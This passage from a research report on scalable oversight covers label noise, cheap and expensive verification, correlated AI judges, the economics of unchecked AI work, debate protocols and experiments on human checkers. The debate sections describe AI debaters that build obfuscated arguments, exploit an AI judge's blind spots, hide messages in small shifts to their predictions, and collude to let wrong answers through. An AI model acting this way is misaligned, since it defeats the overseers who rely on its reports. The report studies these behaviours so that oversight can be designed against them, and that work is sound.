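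A developer can choose which items to relabel. Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling carefully chosen items generally worked better than relabelling every item. For instance, another label is more useful on an item with two conflicting labels than on one with a dozen identical labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, developed algorithms that weigh relabelling an old item against labelling a new one.

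### Errors that lean one way

All of this assumes that errors cancel out. Suppose instead that labellers favour long answers. In six pairs out of seven, the better answer is longer, and they always choose it. In the seventh, it is shorter, and they choose wrongly 70% of the time. The overall error rate is 10%, so by the rule, 1.6 labels should be as useful as one clean label.

On the pairs where the shorter answer is better, however, 1 − 2ε is −0.4, and squaring it removes the minus sign. Because the value is negative, more labels make the reward model more certain of the wrong preference. Relabelling by the same people makes the labels less accurate, since a majority of three is right only 21.6% of the time on these pairs, compared with 30% for a single labeller. The developer needs labellers or instructions without the bias, and a few hundred labels collected that way may be more useful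 than any number from the original group.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) calculates that repeated inspection steadily reduces the chance that an item stays wrong, but acknowledges that real annotators' errors may be correlated. An automatic verifier's errors can be correlated too, and averages can hide this. The verifier's equivalent of 1 − 2ε is J, which is 1 minus the sum of its false-positive and false-negative rates. In the theory that Gupta and Joshi review, random errors slow learning as J falls, stop it at J = 0 and reverse it below zero. A verifier with an overall J of 0.9 can still have a negative J on one kind of answer, where its errors may be exploitable.

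### A cheap check first, an expensive one in doubt

A developer can also run a cheap check on everything and pay for an expensive one only where the cheap result is unclear. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call these weak and strong verification. The weak check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The developer then accepts the answer, rejects it or sends it to the strong check, whose verdict counts as the truth. Three quantities compete:

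- wrong acceptances, the share of wrong answers that get through on the weak score alone
- wrong rejections, the share of right answers that the weak score alone throws out
- strong checks, the share of all answers that go to the expensive check

Keeping both error rates low requires more strong checks. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule has two thresholds if the weak score is calibrated, meaning that answers scoring 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The developer rejects answers below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and strongly checks the rest.

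Say a strong check costs $1, a wrong acceptance costs the developer $10 and a wrong rejection costs $4. Accepting an answer with score w costs $10 × (1 − w) on average, which is less than $1 when w is above 0.9. Rejecting it costs $4 × w on average, which is less than $1 when w is below 0.25. So the developer pays for a strong check when w is between 0.25 and 0.9. It knowingly accepts answers just above 0.9, though nearly one in ten of them is wrong. The two thresholds meet when a strong check costs about $2.86, and above that price the developer stops buying strong checks.

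Even a calibrated weak check reduces the need for strong checks only when its scores are near 0 or 1. If 70% of answers are right, a check that scores every answer 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good answers from bad. In an experiment in which a model solved small Sudoku puzzles step by step, using the strong check on every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. A two-threshold method solved 43.1% with 2.87, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive, the method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% at 2.8.

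The method also sends a small random share of confident cases to the strong check. Otherwise, a developer that accepted everything above 0.9 would never learn that the weak check had begun to fail on those cases. The method's error guarantees hold only on average over all answers, so a developer could keep wrong acceptances below 1% and still leave an exploitable error among them.

### What agreement between AI judges is worth

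A popular weak check is to ask several AI models and trust the verdict when they agree. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6.

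The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the effective number of votes was also about 2 on a test that asked the models to choose the better of two responses.

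More accurate judges can still share the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance, and were together equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

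Mixing strong and weak models raised the number of effective votes to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. A developer can therefore use the number of effective votes to judge how far to trust agreement, but not to choose a panel. Ignoring the correlation can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting every vote as separate evidence produced a statistically significant winner where counting each item once did not.

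Shared errors also change where a developer should use its strong checks. Checking close votes can be the wrong choice, though it seems natural because a unanimous panel looks safe. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated when this happens in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. In their model, nine AI workers each err 20% of the time, except in the 10% of cases where they all rely on the same bad evidence. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can check about a quarter of the cases.

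If bad evidence misleads each worker 80% of the time, checking close votes cuts the error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%, while random checks cut it only to 9.1%. If it misleads each worker 90% of the time, checking close votes leaves an error rate of 10.0%, which is worse than the 9.4% from random checks. The best rule is then to check unanimous votes first, which cuts the error rate to 6.7%. Almost a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong in this case, because all nine workers give the same wrong answer in 39% of cases with bad evidence, but all nine are right in only 13% of ordinary cases, where each errs 20% of the time.

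The verifier must not depend on the same evidence. In the 80% case, if the verifier is always wrong when the shared evidence is bad, checking every verdict gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than checking none. A developer can find out which situation it faces by having a trusted source label a sample of unanimous verdicts as well as close ones.

### When other people bear the harm

The calculations so far charge the developer for all the harm its errors do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, considers what happens when much of the harm falls on others. In their model, a developer verifies an AI's work on a task only if the cost, c_H, is below B, the most it is willing to pay for verification. The cost is

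c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the result to show whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. If an AI can do the task for less than a person's wage but c_H is above B, the developer uses the AI anyway and leaves its work unchecked.

Suppose verifying a batch of AI-written software costs $20,000, and skipping the check causes $50,000 of expected harm. If $10,000 of that harm falls on the developer and $40,000 on people outside the firm, the developer gains $10,000 by skipping the check, while society as a whole loses $30,000. The developer would verify the software if it had to bear more than 40% of the harm. This is why Catalini, Hui and Wu favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which raise B.

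They call the unpriced harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the faulty output passes automated tests and looks like good work until the damage appears. In their model, the size of this harm is the volume of AI work multiplied by the unverified share and by how far the AI has drifted from what people intended. Their examples, such as the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" and the 2021 losses of Zillow's automated house-buying business, show hidden risks building up in automated systems, but they don't show that errors in AI training data build up in the same way.

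How well the argument applies to a feedback signal depends on who suffers from the errors. If a reward model mis-scores arithmetic, the product gets worse and the developer loses customers. But a reward model that favours confident falsehoods may please customers while misinforming everyone they pass the answers on to, so the developer has much less reason to pay for correcting that kind of error.

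The model separates two reasons for leaving work unchecked. In the economic blind spot, somebody could verify the work, but checking it would cost more than the developer will pay, as with auditing every line of a huge AI-written program. In the structural blind spot, no budget would buy a reliable check, because the outcome takes too long to appear or the situation is too uncertain. Liability can shrink the economic blind spot by raising B, but in the structural one the developer can only decide whether to use the AI at all.

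The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people neglect the case where budget is what limits oversight. If AI systems are not much smarter than humans, people could probably understand any single action given enough time, but a developer has to oversee so many actions that it can spend only a little on each. The essay adds that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and spend much more on each one. The developer could then afford to correct some errors it would otherwise leave.

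### If AI makes checking cheap

The economic argument depends on verification staying expensive, but an AI model's judgement already costs less than a cent. Catalini, Hui and Wu account for this by setting the cost of verification in their model at the human price or the AI price, whichever is lower. As computing power grows, the AI price falls towards zero and every task appears affordable to verify.

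They reply that an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so the share of work that counts as verified rises while more of it drifts from what people wanted. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, by Murray, reports that Catalini calls this a false sense of confidence. The model represents this effect with a penalty that multiplies the rate of drift, and simply assumes that the penalty is large.

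The measured correlations suggest that both sides are partly right. Take two AI judges that each get 8% of preference pairs wrong, with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models. Of 1,000 pairs, the first judge gets 80 wrong. The second repeats about 48 of those mistakes and gets the other 32 right, but it also gets about 32 pairs wrong that the first judge got right. A person who reads only the roughly 65 pairs on which the judges disagree finds one of the first judge's errors in every two pairs, compared with one in 12.5 when reading at random. AI checking therefore cuts the reading needed per error found to about a sixth, but only for errors the judges don't share.

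The shared errors become more expensive to find, because only about one agreed pair in 20 is wrong. Suppose a human check costs $1 and always finds the truth, and each uncaught error costs the developer $15. Without the second judge, the developer would pay to check all 1,000 pairs, since each check saves it $1.20 on average. With the second judge, checking an agreed pair saves only about $0.76, so the developer checks only the pairs on which the judges disagree. Its total cost, including the harm from the remaining errors, falls from $1,000 to about $780, but the number of errors left in the data rises from none to 48. If much of the harm from those errors falls on other people, adding the second judge can leave them worse off.

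Their reply is weaker where a check doesn't rely on another model's judgement. A program that checks mathematical proofs doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof, although, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it certifies only the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept that some work, such as proofs, is much easier to verify than to produce. But they count any check that people can fully codify, such as a unit test, as part of doing the work instead of as human verification. Their claim that human verification stays expensive is therefore partly true by definition, and it leaves open how much of a developer's checking will still need a human.

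## Theory of debate: how much a judge must check and what finding a flaw costs

A developer that can't have people read every answer can train a second model to look for flaws, and ask a person to examine only the spot it names. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model, rewarded for exposing faults, objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single call to a software library. Soon they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, which a person can look up without reading the program.

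### One step out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* works out how little the judge needs to read. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that depends on n bits of input, and the judge reads some bits of the input and of what they wrote. The debate query complexity of the question is the fewest bits the judge can read while still guaranteeing that the debater who is right can win, whatever the other does. The length of the debate doesn't count towards this number.

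A method called cross-examination keeps this number small. It treats the computation behind the answer as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, ending with the answer.
2. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks that one operation.

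If Alice's answer is wrong, she must have gotten at least one gate wrong, so an honest Bob can always name a wrong gate. If her work is right, any gate he names will pass the check. The judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. Reading the gate's number takes log₂(size) bits, and checking the gate takes the other three.

A circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) has 20-bit gate numbers, so the judge reads 23 bits. For a circuit a thousand times larger, the judge reads only ten more bits. If checking one step took a dollar's worth of a person's time, checking every step would cost about $1 million, while checking just the step Bob names would cost $1.

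The paper's main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can decide with a transcript length and judge's working time that grow no faster than some fixed power of n. For all of these problems, the judge needs only O(log n) queries, or at most a fixed multiple of log n. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out, step by step, what the judge would conclude from the whole transcript, and Bob names a faulty step. If the input has 2²⁰ bits and the judge's reasoning would take n² steps, the judge reads 2 × 20 + 3 = 43 bits.

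This can't be improved much. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each based on those before it, could end up reading any of at most about 2^q different bits. If any of a million input bits might affect the answer, the judge therefore needs to read about 20 bits, and letting the judge choose at random reduces this by at most three.

### Who pays to find the flaw

The 23 bits measure only the judge's work. Bob has to find the faulty gate among a million, and the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If Alice has written out the whole circuit, a Bob with limited computing power can redo her computation and compare, which takes about as much work as the computation itself. But when an argument is too long to write out, as many are, Alice states only her main claims and expands whichever one Bob disputes, as in the software example, so Bob has to know which claim to dispute.

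A dishonest debater, Alice, can make it infeasible for her opponent, Bob, to find the flaw in her argument. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, she claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. To find out which one, he would have to factor the number, a problem hard enough that RSA encryption relies on it for security. If he picks a range at random, Alice splits it into ten smaller ranges and he must guess again. After six rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a million.

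This is called an obfuscated argument. Bob is like an overseer who knows a batch's error rate but not which labels are wrong. The judge can't take his word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier debate experiments.

One solution is to make Alice write everything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that for a computation of T steps, the honest debater then needs only about T × log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with T. The judge can also question a copy of either debater that hasn't seen the earlier exchange, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

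This guarantee covers only arguments that a person with enough time could have checked from beginning to end. For the software change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Writing this documentation could take far more work than writing the code.

### Doubting an argument without locating the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob, who no longer has to find the flaw, estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that part and continues in the same way until a human judges the last claim. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong.

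In the prime-number example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't exploit his ignorance. Suppose she picks a range at random and says 10% is too high. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always hold a dishonest Alice to about this level, on average over many questions, without needing too much more computation than she does. How much more depends heavily on q, the number of parts in each split, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 1,536 for three parts and more than ten billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody can run the procedure that constructs him because it needs the true answers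 at every step, so developers would have to hope that training finds him.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts change the conclusion only slightly. For example, the case for a drug is stable if it rests on two-thirds of studies showing that the drug works, because discrediting a few of them doesn't overturn the majority. A mathematical proof is unstable, because one false step can ruin it. Alice loses on average with an unstable argument even when it is correct, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The resulting feedback signal has some false negatives, which is the tradeoff for avoiding false positives.

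An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

### Sampling arguments that can survive some errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a random draw. Suppose that Alice needs a majority of the published papers on a question to support her conclusion, and claims that two-thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or at least a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of the papers she counts as support at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she misreported.

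If Alice instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false claim could change the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him show that her argument is this sensitive, and she loses immediately.

Each paper's findings may rest on further claims. If the sensitivity is s at each of h levels (s is 4 in the two-thirds example), one debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/s^h. With three levels and s = 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it 95% of the time. The table compares the work required if each claim rests on 99 others, assuming that Alice can answer a claim without working through everything it rests on.

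| Method | Human judgements | Claims the debaters must work through |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every claim at the lowest level | 970,299 | About 980,000 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | About 980,000 |
| Random sampling, repeated 190 times | 190 | About 56,000 |

Prover-estimator debate handles the same kinds of argument, but its guarantee for Bob holds only on average over many questions, and his best strategy depends on Alice's. Under the sampling protocol, the guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

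Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, Bob and the judge must consult human judgement at least 58 times between them to be right 95% of the time. That count includes Bob's predictions of what a person would say. A protocol can therefore move this work from the judge to Bob, as doubly-efficient debate does, but can't eliminate it.

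Bob doesn't have to know which of Alice's claims are false. For a majority vote, he only has to count how many papers she could lose and draw one at random. An ordinary program, which has no incentive to skip the work, could do that.

### Doing without the second debater

Debate assumes that two models are equally capable and properly motivated to argue, and that at least one is truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say these assumptions may be unrealistic. Both models may be wrong, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets its AI judge reject both answers. In one published debate, the judge marked both answers incorrect, with 70% confidence in each verdict.

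Chen and colleagues propose using interactive proofs instead, a technique from cryptography and complexity theory in which a weak verifier questions a single powerful prover. In one version, the model lists every question its argument puts to human judgement, along with the answers. It commits to the list with a kind of digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. It then proves that its conclusion follows from the list, and the verifier compares a few random entries with real human judgements.

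A judge can check a random sample of the answers if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share ε of them were wrong. The number of answers the judge must check is then proportional to 1/ε. If the argument tolerates 1% wrong answers, the model must falsify more than 1% of them to make a false conclusion follow, and 300 random checks would miss every false answer less than 5% of the time.

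Chen and colleagues also show that one check is enough if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a smooth formula that a false list of answers could match at only a few points. A database can be converted into that form, but there is little reason to think that human judgement follows such a formula. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers' proof that no interactive proof of this kind can work for every computation. If a single wrong answer can change the conclusion, the verifier has to check every answer.

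Debate is still more flexible. Li and colleagues point out that the single-prover method needs a description of the whole computation at the start, whereas debaters can break up a problem as they go.

### Judges who make mistakes

Most of these proofs treat a human judgement as correct by definition. The 2023 paper allows for disagreement by having Alice predict how people would split. In its example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the developer asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

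The number of ratings needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. It depends on K, which limits how far the final probability can move when raters' answers shift a little. When K is 1, the formula gives about 20 million ratings to settle one objection, because raters' opinions must be measured to within about a sixth of a percentage point. Even a less cautious calculation gives hundreds of thousands. Few developers would pay for that many ratings at $1 each.

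More ratings also don't help if most raters make the same mistake, because the protocol rewards the debater who predicts the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions.

Models in training learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports training debaters by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker AI model as the judge. Critics had considerably more difficulty learning to convince the judge of the true solution than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. Word limits of up to 150 words stopped the exploitation but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. Short debates therefore save the judge time but risk missing the errors that take longest to explain.

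### Debaters who gain by staying silent

In the debate proofs, one debater's gain is the other's loss, and neither cares about anything else, so Bob has no reason to ignore a flaw he has found. But if searching takes effort, he may have a reason not to look for one. Like the auditor in the solver–auditor game, he gains less from searching as Alice becomes more honest, and he stops once the expected reward no longer justifies the effort. The judge can't tell whether Bob stopped searching or searched carefully and found nothing, because he raises no objection in either case.

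Debaters may also want something besides winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that argues for a correct verdict while pursuing a hidden aim. For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe might choose true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance.

The proof uses the version of debate in which Alice predicts raters' answers. She can shift each prediction slightly in a direction that encodes a hidden message. If the shifts are small enough, an honest Bob will almost never have grounds to object, and Alice will win about as often as she would without them. The hidden information still adds up, growing with the number of steps and the square of the shift.

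Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob challenge the average error in Alice's recent predictions as well as any single prediction. Averaging over four times as many predictions halves the smallest shift he can detect, but gives the judge more predictions to audit.

The verdict stays correct in their model, but a hidden aim could also give Bob a reason to let a wrong answer through. Suppose he scores 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the effects of Alice's wrong answer are worth 3 to him. He gets 1 if he exposes the flaw and 2 (−1 + 3) if he concedes. The proofs of honest debate don't cover this case because they assume he cares only about the score. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, they could easily share such an aim. They could also share blind spots, and Bob would then miss the flaw even with no motive to hide it.

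A debater can also help the judge by conceding. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their differences step by step towards a consensus. With one pair of advisers, this improved the weakest judges' results by an average of 6.3% compared with debate, but worsened those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. According to the paper, this is because stronger judges can learn from the conflict, while weaker ones find a consensus easier to verify. Weaker judges are probably also less able to notice when an adviser has given in too easily.

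## Experiments on people and models asked to correct errors

The theory of the paid checker predicts that people correct less when correcting takes more work, and more when it pays better. Recent experiments have varied both the work and the pay, mostly with crowdworkers hired to review an AI's suggestions. The results fit the prediction about work better than the one about pay. Few of these experiments can show whether people noticed the errors they left uncorrected.

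### When correcting takes extra work

In a large preregistered experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. Beside each table was a value that an AI had supposedly read from it, and the person had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the values themselves, which let them control the errors. They randomly varied three things:

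- whether people who flagged a value as wrong also had to type the right one
- whether the first three values were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee

They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

People who had to type the right value flagged fewer values and accepted more of the wrong ones, as the theory predicts. But they also raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). Only three of the seven scored values were right, so the two-point gain means false alarms on those three fell by about five percentage points or more. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, time spent and other characteristics.

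Some people may have knowingly accepted a wrong value to save a few seconds of typing. Others may only have suspected an error, looked for a better number, and either given up or found that the AI's number was right. The drop in false alarms suggests that some people did the latter, but the experiment didn't record what participants believed. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging creates no extra work for the people doing it.

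Whether people caught an error also depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) covers 3,466 hours of work by 78 professional annotators, who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. Deleting a false box takes two clicks, while adding a missing one can mean adjusting it frame by frame. Annotators finished sooner and missed fewer faces with an AI that suggested too many boxes than with one that suggested only those it was confident about. A developer can therefore get more errors corrected by choosing an AI whose mistakes are quick to fix.

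In the other study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians labeled medical terms in patients' notes. When the software had already filled in some annotations, the clinicians corrected wrong labels, but they were slower to remove wrongly highlighted phrases and added fewer annotations of their own. In exit surveys they said they had been thorough, so they probably didn't know what they had missed.

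### Why a small bonus changes little

The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no meaningful effect on accuracy. This is only weak evidence against models in which checkers respond to pay, because those models would predict little response to such a small bonus. Spending another 30 seconds on each of the ten tables would take five minutes, which at £9 an hour is worth £0.75, as much as the bonus itself. If the extra care doubled a checker's chance of winning the bonus from 10% to 20%, it would earn them only £0.075 more on average.

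*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, offered a much larger incentive for accuracy. Crowdworkers judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and those who got at least 80% right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate. For a worker who rates 14 sentences in an hour, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% would raise the chance of the bonus from about 16% to 28%, which is worth about seven minutes' pay. The study paid workers by the hour, so they lost no money by working more slowly.

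The bonus made people slower but not clearly more accurate. On sentences where the AI fact-checker was unsure, unaided workers were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference chance could easily explain. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons. When workers could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts, the bonus didn't stop them from following the wrong ones.

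Money had a clearer effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When correct answers earned money, participants asked for AI advice less often and, when advice was available, gave more correct answers. These participants saw advice only if they asked for it, whereas Jain and colleagues' workers saw it on every item. Pay may have more effect on whether people consult an AI than on whether they resist a wrong answer they have already seen.

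An experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* paid some people extra for solving problems themselves. It gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, so time spent on one image left less for the others. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned £0.06 for every right answer. Another earned £0.03 for a right answer and £0.03 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned £0.03 for a right answer and an extra £0.06 for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

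| Payment | AI answers accepted without trying | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Very small sums changed how people worked but barely changed their accuracy. With 60 people in each group, chance could easily produce accuracy differences of this size, although the paper reports them as highly significant. The group with the targeted bonus also completed fewer images. Multiplying the average number of images completed by the average accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers per person in that group, compared with 16.3 for those paid only for right answers.

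Some participants said they chose to solve images even when they agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. When participants chose to solve an image themselves, the group with a bonus on every image submitted the AI's own answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% for the group without one. Some of those matches must have been honest, since people working alone often reach the same right answer as the AI.

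A fair test of the theory would have to offer rewards above and below the break-even point. Suppose 30 extra seconds of checking costs a worker £0.075 of time and raises the chance of catching an error from 60% to 80%. The extra checking is then worthwhile only if the reward per catch exceeds £0.075 / (0.2 × error rate).

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Reward per catch at which extra care pays |
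|---|---|
| 57%, as in Beck and colleagues' scored tables | £0.66 |
| 10% | £3.75 |
| 5% | £7.50 |
| 1% | £37.50 |

An experimenter could tell all participants the error rate, pay one group half the break-even reward and another group twice the break-even reward, and charge both for false alarms. The theory predicts a sharp increase in checking from the first group to the second, but not from no bonus to a tiny one.

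The test would also need enough errors to measure. Checking 100 tables would take about 80 minutes at the pace of Beck and colleagues' participants, and at a 5% error rate those tables would contain only five errors. The test should also use errors that extra time can help people find, since Beck and colleagues suspect their participants were already doing their best.

### Errors in plain sight

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers had the information they needed to spot the error in the score. Some teachers saw work with four right answers and a fair score of 8, while others saw work with only one right answer and a fair score of 2. The researchers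 randomly attributed the score of 5 to a colleague or to an AI. Every teacher then had to enter a grade, so correcting the error took no more work than repeating it.

When the original score was too low, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair score if the original was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair score by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original score was too high, the label made no significant difference. The original score was 3 points off, so teachers on average left uncorrected roughly half or more of an error they could have found by counting.

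Extra work can't explain this, and neither can pay, because the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers who rated the AI as more competent left more of the harsh error in place, but the teachers gave those ratings after grading and may have been justifying what they had just done. Some teachers may also have disagreed with the "fair" score, since several commented that grades should account for illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances.

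Attitudes to AI were also the strongest predictor of performance in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong values, but they also rejected more correct ones. Whether participants saw three right or three wrong values at the start made no difference, so people's existing attitudes appear to have mattered more than their first impressions of this AI.

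The sceptics' advantage may depend on the error rate. With four of the seven scored values wrong, someone who flagged everything would score 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. If only 5% of values were wrong, the sceptics' extra false alarms could easily outweigh the additional errors they caught. For the same reason, making people type a correction might raise accuracy more when the AI is usually right, though it would still let more wrong values through.

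### People who didn't object to a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labellers notice a wrong selection, such as a misclick, when asked to explain it. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For some pairs, they then explained their choice on a new page that showed only the response they had selected. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the other response instead, under a heading that said they had selected it.

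Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's written explanation said that the response was not the one they had chosen. By this measure, participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants detected none. Nine of those 39 described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

The explanations suggest different reasons for not objecting:

| What the explanation referred to | Swaps | Example |
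|---|---|---|
| The response that Wu had swapped in | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped-in response had |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details missing from the response on the page |
| Neither response in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

People who praised details of the swapped-in response had presumably read it without realising that they had rejected it a moment earlier. They seem either to have been unable to detect the error or to have had a preference too weak to remember. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much above the 50% expected from guessing, so many may have had no strong preference between the two responses. Vague praise looks more like indifference, though a person who noticed the swap and wanted to move on could also have written it.

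The 69 explanations that matched the original choice are harder to interpret. The people who wrote them may have relied on memory without reading the new page, or they may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. The nine people who later described the swap are the most likely to have knowingly left an error, but they may have realized what had happened only when they looked back. They account for 36 swaps, or 18% of the total.

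Objecting can also be risky. Wu admitted only workers with approval rates of at least 95%, and someone who needs that rating to get work may hesitate to tell a client that its page is broken. A researcher could test this by adding a button marked "I didn't choose this" and paying a bonus for using it correctly. A large rise in objections would suggest that people had been noticing swaps and staying silent, although the button might also prompt them to look harder.

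### AI judges told they had chosen the other answer

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind today's best. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. In the next message, the experimenter calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one better. The model's original answer stayed in the conversation, so the model could check which response it had chosen.

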